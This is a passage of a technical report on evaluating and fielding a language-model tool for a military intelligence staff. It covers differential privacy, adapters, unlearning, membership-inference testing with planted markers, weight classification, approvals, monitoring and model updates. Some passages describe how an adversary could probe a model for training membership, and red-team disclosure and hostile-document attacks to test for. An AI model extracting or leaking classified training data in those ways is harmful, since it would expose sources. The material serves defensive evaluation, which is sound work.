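In 2025, Google published a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

At each training step, software calculates how every sequence in a batch would change the weights. It shortens any change that exceeds a maximum length, adds up the changes and adds random noise to the total. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the maximum length. In any one direction, the noise is comparable to the most that one sequence can contribute. A pattern shared by 10,000 sequences can be up to 16,000 times stronger than the noise, so the model can still learn it.

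The guarantee is weaker for repeated text because each copy counted as a separate record. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times. For a sequence with seven copies, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of the training data by giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing the next 50 it produced with the original. It counted exact matches and those within 10% of the original. VaultGemma produced none, while every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, produced some. This is good evidence that differential privacy suppresses copying, including from documents that the formal guarantee barely covers.

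However, the model is much less capable. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of Google's ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11 | 40 | 6 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 52 | 71 | 51 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39 | 61 | 48 |

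Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. The staff could avoid some of this loss by starting from an ordinary commercial model and applying differential privacy only while training on its own reports. The commercial model's original training data would be unprotected, which is Google's objection to this approach, but that data contains none of the staff's secrets. The bigger problem is that the staff has so few reports. If each report fills one sequence, the whole collection is less than half of one VaultGemma batch, so far fewer reports share any given pattern, and the noise added by differential privacy hides more of what they have in common.

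### Private training and missing facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that when privately trained models can't learn a rare fact, they tend to make something up instead of admitting that they don't know. Models wrote encyclopedia articles, and software checked their statements against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of statements by VaultGemma, a privately trained model, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which came out before the Wikipedia articles were written, scored 39.1%. On AI topics, VaultGemma did better than GPT-2, with 43.2% against 27.7%, but was still well behind Gemma 3.

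They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Ordinary training raised its share of correct statements on AI topics from 33% to 38%. With differential privacy, the share was 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at the stricter ε = 8, which removed the benefit of training. These differences are small, and the software that checked the statements often disagreed with human reviewers. But the reviewers, who read articles on 30 topics, also found more unsupported claims in the output of the model trained with differential privacy.

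In another experiment, the researchers trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeated at different rates. At ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn a single fact, even when each one appeared 900 times over the whole training. The facts were lost even though ε = 13 is a very weak guarantee, which lets a single record change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to about 442,000.

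Models trained with differential privacy also tend to repeat the same false statements, so asking a question five times and taking the majority answer wouldn't help much. Differential privacy may be suitable for teaching a model the staff's abbreviations and report formats, which thousands of reports share, but the staff still needs retrieval to look up a brigade's location.

### Separate models and removable adapters

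One way to protect secrets without adding noise is to train a separate model for each group of readers. One model per classification level isn't enough, because all 500 users hold a Secret clearance but differ in compartments and nationality. The headquarters would need at least four models: one each for ORCHARD members, other analysts from the home country, officers from country A, and officers from country B. It could train each one only on reports that all its users may read, and would need to test each one's accuracy separately. A headquarters with ten compartments could have as many as 1,024 combinations of membership.

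Adapters are cheaper. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition. Where the model has a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. B could have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they would contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The staff could train one adapter on ORCHARD reports and have the server load it only for members of the compartment. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

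With a separate adapter for each compartment, protection again depends on a small program that checks membership and loads files, which engineers can test thoroughly. They should check that the server doesn't leave the adapter active for the next user, or mix up users whose questions it processes together. Analysts who belong to two compartments are a harder case. Adding two adapters together may produce a model that does badly on both subjects, and training one for each combination would again require the 1,024 versions.

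LoRA also seems to reduce copying. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared it with training all the weights of GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. The models trained with LoRA produced almost no plagiarised text and still did their tasks well. But the study measured similarity of wording, so it doesn't justify training one adapter on everything and giving it to all 500 users.

### Redaction and unlearning

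The staff could delete names, places and dates from the reports before training. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies showing that simple anonymisation protects too little. As with the source in the ministry, details that are harmless on their own can together identify someone who isn't named. Deleting all such details would protect sources better, but it would also remove much of what the staff wants the model to learn.

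Mistakes are harder to correct in a trained model than in a retrieval system. If administrators found 50 Top Secret reports in a retrieval system by mistake, they would delete the reports and their copies. If a model had already been trained on the reports, they could try unlearning, which means changing the model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

The only sure way to check unlearning is to compare the model with one trained without the 50 reports, and a staff that has such a model doesn't need unlearning. Without one, testers can only look for remaining traces. The model may refuse a direct question about a report but answer a reworded one, and later training may bring the information back. The planted biographies in *Hubble* give researchers a demanding test of unlearning methods, because a method has to remove one person's details precisely and the researchers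 know how often the model saw them. Wei and colleagues present this test as material for further research, and the staff shouldn't treat unlearning as a way to clean up a spill.

It is safer to keep a copy of the weights from before the training and a list of every report used. Administrators can then withdraw the contaminated model, return to the old copy and train again without the 50 reports. If the staff trains several adapters on separate sets of reports, it has to retrain only the adapters whose sets included any of the 50.

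### Planted markers and membership inference

Testers can measure how much a model has memorised by planting texts that occur nowhere else. Suppose they write 1,999 invented reports, each with a made-up code name and secret. Software randomly picks 1,000 for training and withholds the other 999. After training, testers give the model the text before each secret and calculate the probability that it writes the secret next.

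This is a form of membership inference, which means working out from a model whether a particular text was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues use the following formula, where N is the number of withheld texts and w is the number of those that score at least as high as the text in question:

p = (1 + w) / (N + 1)

If a trained marker scores higher than all 999 withheld markers, its p-value is 0.001. About one of the 1,000 trained markers would score that high by luck, so if 40 do, the model has probably memorised about 39 of them. Choosing at random which markers to train on makes the two groups comparable. Cooper and colleagues had to work much harder to make a fair comparison between books, because an author's newer books quoted older texts that the model had already seen.

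Testers should repeat some of the markers four or 16 times and reword some in several ways, since real facts also get repeated and reworded. They should also ask about each secret in ordinary questions, because an analyst won't type the first half of a report. If the staff has the model's weights, software can directly calculate the probability that the model will produce each secret. Testers who can only ask questions will miss a lot, because a secret with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each answer would stay hidden in 1,000 attempts about 90% of the time.

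A clean result supports only a narrow claim. If 300 independent markers, each planted once, all fail to appear, the staff can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar texts would appear in response to the same questions. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to find memorisation isn't evidence of its absence, because a different prompt might reveal it. The invented reports may also be easier or harder to memorise than real ones.

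The fact that a document was used in training can itself be secret. An enemy with access to the model could test it with one of his own documents, and a high score would suggest that the headquarters had obtained a copy. Differential privacy directly limits this kind of inference, but only for documents that appear once or twice in the training data.

A model that has learned 1,000 invented reports as markers may repeat them to analysts. The staff could set all the reports in a fictional country, so that anyone would recognise them as invented. They could also train a second model without the markers for actual use, but it would differ slightly from the model that passed the test.

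### How secret the weights are

No published American policy appears to state how to classify the weights of a model trained on classified data. Under the general rule for derived material, anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its markings. It is unclear whether training counts as restating. A model's weights are not a readable summary of its training data, but the extraction experiments show that people can sometimes recover text from that data.

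If no specific policy exists, the cautious course is to give the weights the same label as an answer that draws on every training report. A model trained on the staff's whole collection would then be Secret, in the ORCHARD compartment and closed to all allies, so most of the people the staff wanted the tool for couldn't use it.

Every answer would need the same label, because nobody can tell which reports influenced a given answer. Even a translation of a newspaper article would count as ORCHARD material. An official could approve the release of individual answers, but not thousands a day. With retrieval, an answer's label depends only on the passages the model received for that question.

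A supplier might propose a lower classification label for weights trained with differential privacy. This would be reasonable to consider if ε were small and each secret appeared in only one record. An official would still have to decide whether raising an adversary's suspicion from 1% to 7% is acceptable, and the answer may be different for a fuel delivery than for an agent's name.

The classification label also has to cover the by-products of training. Engineers usually save the weights many times during training, together with logs and files of proposed weight changes. Any of these may contain as much of the classified reports as the finished model does. The supplier therefore can't take them away to improve its commercial product, and the staff has to guard or destroy them as carefully as the reports.

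## Deciding to field the system and keeping the evidence current

Suppose the intelligence staff keeps using retrieval rather than training a model on its reports, and the tool has met all five claims in its assurance case. Someone still has to decide whether 500 people may rely on it, for which work and for how long.

### Who decides

Several people have to agree to field the tool. The authorizing official has to accept the security risk of running it on the Secret network, and the official in charge of the ORCHARD compartment has to allow the search program to index that compartment's reports. The commander has to accept the risk that the tool will give wrong advice.

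In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz discuss NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026. Both read it as making commanders and agency heads accountable for military AI. Horowitz supports this but sees a gap between the memorandum's wording and what people believe the administration will do.

A commander who wants the tool may be too willing to accept its risks. The testers should therefore write a short summary that the commander can't edit. It should give the threshold and result for each claim and list what they could not test. If a later version misses a threshold, the commander may still approve it but must sign a written explanation.

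### Approvals with limits and an end date

The commander doesn't have to choose between banning the tool and giving it to everyone. A limited approval could look like this:

| Limit | What the commander approves | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Finding and summarising facts in English reports from the last five years | The tool refers questions about routes and targets to a duty officer |
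| Users | 50 trained analysts for the first month, then all 500 users | A list of accounts |
| Network | The headquarters' Secret network | Engineers install no link to other systems |
| Version | One model, one search program and their settings | The server refuses to load files with a different identifying code |
| Time | 90 days | The language model switches off and ordinary search remains |

Starting with 50 of the 500 users limits the damage from rare faults. If each user asks ten questions a day, the group asks 15,000 in a month. A fault that affects one question in 5,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that time. With all 500 users, the same fault would appear about once a day.

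An approval's end date should depend on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Suppose the tool scored 92.5% against a threshold of 90%, and its accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month as the enemy renames and moves units. Accuracy would drop to the threshold after five months, so a 90-day approval leaves time for a retest. The commander could extend the approval once, for two weeks, if the end date falls during an operation.

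The Pentagon already uses such approvals for defences against drones. A department announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must document the reasons. For the staff's tool, the commander should also document the reasons for an approval, because people will want to examine that decision after an accident.

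### The 30-day rule and the waiver board

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of 9 January directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can go into use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy requires that fast deployment be possible, but doesn't order every headquarters to switch models within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month mandate to NSPM-11, but its public text contains no such deadline.

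The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and security authorizations. The department's test manuals are policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive them for the staff's tool. A waiver would save time, but the staff would learn nothing more about the tool's faults. The staff should therefore record the waived test as a gap in the assurance case.

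The January strategy sets no end date for these waivers. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, a new Department of Homeland Security policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, and Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these waivers also have no expiration date and need no independent review.

The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing and reports to Congress. His memo limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. The armed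 services' own test agencies run most of the tests, but fewer people outside the services now check the plans and results.

### What NSPM-11 made due

The White House signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 and gave agencies 90 or 120 days for most of the work. The table lists the documents that matter most for testing.

| Document | Who is responsible | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September |
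| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Computing roadmap, including an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director | 3 September |
| Strategy for AI risk management, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October |
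| Standard methods for testing AI, including while it is in service | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October |

No public version of the governance policy or the updated directive seems to have appeared by late October. It is unclear whether agencies finished the risk strategy and the test methods on time. Both were due at the White House for review, not for publication, and the memorandum requires agencies to publish the test methods only "where appropriate". The staff therefore can't count on having an official method for testing its tool.

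Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it doesn't apply directly to a question-answering tool, but its revision will show how far the department is willing to shorten testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops and asking how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing.

Kane and Chaudhry criticize NSPM-11 for not naming an office responsible for assurance or funding it. This is mostly fair, since the memorandum names the officials who must write the test methods but not those who will test each system, and the test range depends on future funding. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that Congress has at least required senior Pentagon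 officials to form an AI Futures Steering Committee, which will develop policy on evaluating AI.

### Speed against testing

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay is dangerous. The January strategy treats military AI as a race and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth calling barriers in testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, similarly argues in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) that no approach is risk-free, so the agency should experiment and correct its course as it goes.

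The methods a new tool would replace also have faults, such as the outdated target database behind the Minab strike. Some faults appear only in real use, so longer testing beforehand would not reveal them.

Critics reply that commanders can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured. Kane and Chaudhry, who welcome the removal of many old barriers, argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose because soldiers will stop using a tool that fails in ways they can't predict. In September three Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon that recent events had increased their concern about its priorities. Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that they worry adopting AI before governance was in place may have led to faulty operations. The public evidence on Minab doesn't settle whether it did, because officials describe an old record and missing checks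 rather than a model that was too new.

As a rough calculation, suppose analysts answer 5,000 questions a day and get 80% right with the old search software, but would get 90% right with the new tool. Two more months of testing would then mean 30,000 more wrong answers. Suppose also that the testing would find and remove a dangerous fault that affects one in 1,000 of the new tool's answers, or 300 over those two months. Waiting is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than 100 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong one. It probably doesn't do that much harm in a summary of road conditions, but it easily could in the selection of targets. The 90% is also an assumption, since nobody knows the tool's accuracy before the accuracy test.

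Testing can also take place throughout development, so that it doesn't delay the system at the end. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and ask users for feedback throughout, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The GAO found that these practices were largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for the programs that account for most of its weapons spending. The department fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

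### Accreditation and the British approach

A headquarters could save time by using a model that another agency has already examined. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for American forces, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for this work. Its reviewers were to assess how developers had built and validated each model. The announcement gave no pass marks, so a headquarters would still need an accredited model's evaluation report. The headquarters would also have to test the model with its own reports and permissions.

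Britain's general rules for military AI are more binding than those of the United States. The six American tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who led a GAO review of the tenets, as saying that the memo is "not a department instruction". The British Ministry of Defence's directive imposes duties, including a requirement that defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI. British officials who ignore these duties break a rule, though British projects may not comply any better in practice.

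The GAO review, published in October 2026, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although one of the tenets encourages monitoring. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The division that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department agreed to address the shortage.

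### Monitoring the tool in use

The staff can monitor accuracy by drawing 100 real questions at random each week and having analysts check the tool's answers against the reports. Chance alone will move the weekly score by several points. If the tool's true accuracy is 92.5%, an alarm set at 85 or fewer correct answers would go off falsely about once every two and a half years. If accuracy falls to 85%, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off in any one week and a 96% chance of going off within four weeks. At ten minutes per answer, the checks take about 17 hours a week.

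When the score drops, the staff needs to know whether the software or the reports have changed. Engineers can keep a frozen copy of the collection and have the tool answer the same 200 questions every night, once from the frozen copy and once from the live one. If the answers from the frozen copy get worse by more than the usual variation between runs, something in the model, the search program or the settings has changed. If only the answers from the live collection get worse, the likely cause is new or missing reports.

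User ratings are less useful for this. A user may give an answer top marks without noticing that it leaves out a minefield. The January strategy ties future funding mainly to measures of use and mission impact, but a tool can also be popular because it answers quickly and confidently.

### Changes that require a new test

Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a continuing decision, with conditions set in advance for when evidence expires and an owner for each remaining uncertainty. The staff can write such conditions into the approval, along with the tests that each change requires.

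| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New or compressed model | All five claims |
| New tool, such as access to the logistics database | Disclosure, attacks through hostile documents, and complete runs of the tasks that use it |
| New data source | Accuracy on its reports, their labels, and how quickly corrections get through |
| New mission or region | Accuracy on questions from the new work |
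| New group of users | Their permissions, and a supervised trial |
| Repair to the server or search program | The 200 fixed questions first, and all the claims if answers change |

Under the Pentagon's new rule for counter-drone weapons, the services repeat a safety review only if a "material change" creates a new risk. That saves work when a system's parts have predictable effects. But engineers can't tell from the size of a change to a language model how much its answers will differ, so the staff should treat every new model as a material change. They should also name someone other than the supplier to decide whether other changes are material.

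### Whether to install a new model

Three months after fielding, the supplier releases a new model. Testers ask the tool the same 1,000 questions with the old model and with the new one.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 900 | 25 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 35 |

The new model fixes 40 answers and breaks 25, so accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94%. To check whether this gain of 1.5 points could be luck, testers look only at the 65 questions on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

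(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 = 3.46

If the two models were equally good, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 3.46, so the gain isn't statistically clear. Still, the data fit a true difference of anywhere from −0.1 to +3.1 points, so the new model is probably better on average and very unlikely to be much worse. Testers would need about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a real gain of 1.5 points.

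More questions wouldn't settle the decision, however, because some mistakes do more harm than others. An analyst has to read the 25 broken answers, which takes about four hours at ten minutes each. Suppose the new model declined 13 questions about weapons, misread tables in seven and left out the date of a report in three. In the other two, it failed to mention an air-defence battery described in a report it had received. Suppose also that most of the 40 fixes concern the spelling of place names.

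Two such omissions per 1,000 questions would mean about ten a day at 5,000 questions a day. An estimate based on two cases is very uncertain, and the true number could be from one to 36 a day. Testers should first run both questions several times with each model, because the old one may also leave out the battery sometimes. They can then write 200 new questions about air defences. If the new model again omits batteries more often than the old one, the staff should keep the old model, even though the new one scores higher overall.

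The staff may not be able to keep the old model if the supplier is withdrawing it. In that case, the commander can approve the new one but exclude questions about air defences from its use. Analysts would answer those questions with ordinary search until a later version passes testing.

All of this fits into 30 days if the questions and a test copy of the network already exist. Scoring both sets of answers takes about 33 hours at a minute per answer, software can run the disclosure attempts overnight, and a red team needs two weeks. Testing every new model would be difficult, because if each of the eight companies with classified agreements released one every two months, the staff would have four to test every month. It should test only those it would seriously consider installing. The staff also has to replace some of the questions regularly, because engineers who adjust the search program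 after each test will gradually fit it to questions they have seen.

### Going back to the old version

If a fault appears after the update, administrators need to restore the old version quickly. Engineers should save the old model together with its search index, its settings and the instructions given to it, because the update may change these and the old model may not work properly with the new ones. They should also practise the switch before the update, with a target time such as 15 minutes. For a cloud service, the contract has to require the supplier to keep the old model available, since the supplier might otherwise remove it.

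A complete record of versions helps here. Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that write software with the help of AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule doesn't cover the staff's tool, but the staff could keep the same kind of record and add the search index and the settings.

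Restoring the old version doesn't correct answers that people have already used. If the faulty model ran for two weeks, it answered 70,000 questions. The staff can search the log for questions about air defences, rerun them on the old model and compare the answers. If the faulty model left out a battery, someone has to warn the analyst who asked and anyone who received the briefing.

### Reporting incidents

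In NSPM-11, the White House defines AI incident response to include unintentional "performance degradation" as well as data loss and attacks. A run of wrong answers can therefore be an incident even if no secret gets out. The staff could require a report whenever the tool discloses closed information, a wrong answer reaches a plan, or an analyst catches a dangerous mistake in time. Reports of caught mistakes are especially useful because they reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. If analysts catch 30% of the tool's mistakes, they miss about 70 for every 30 they report.

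Each fault report should include the question, the answer, the passages the model received and the software version. It needs the same classification label as those passages, which makes it hard to share. The staff can write an unclassified version for other headquarters that use the same model, with an invented example that triggers the same fault.

Someone also has to organise the sharing of such reports. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where Pentagon organisations could have compared experiences, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four organisations told the GAO they had problems during this time that closer collaboration could have eased. The council resumed meeting but had no charter stating its duties or how often it must meet.

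Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October 2026 proposal that would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Until such a rule exists, the staff can use its contract to require the supplier to report any serious fault that another customer finds in the same model.
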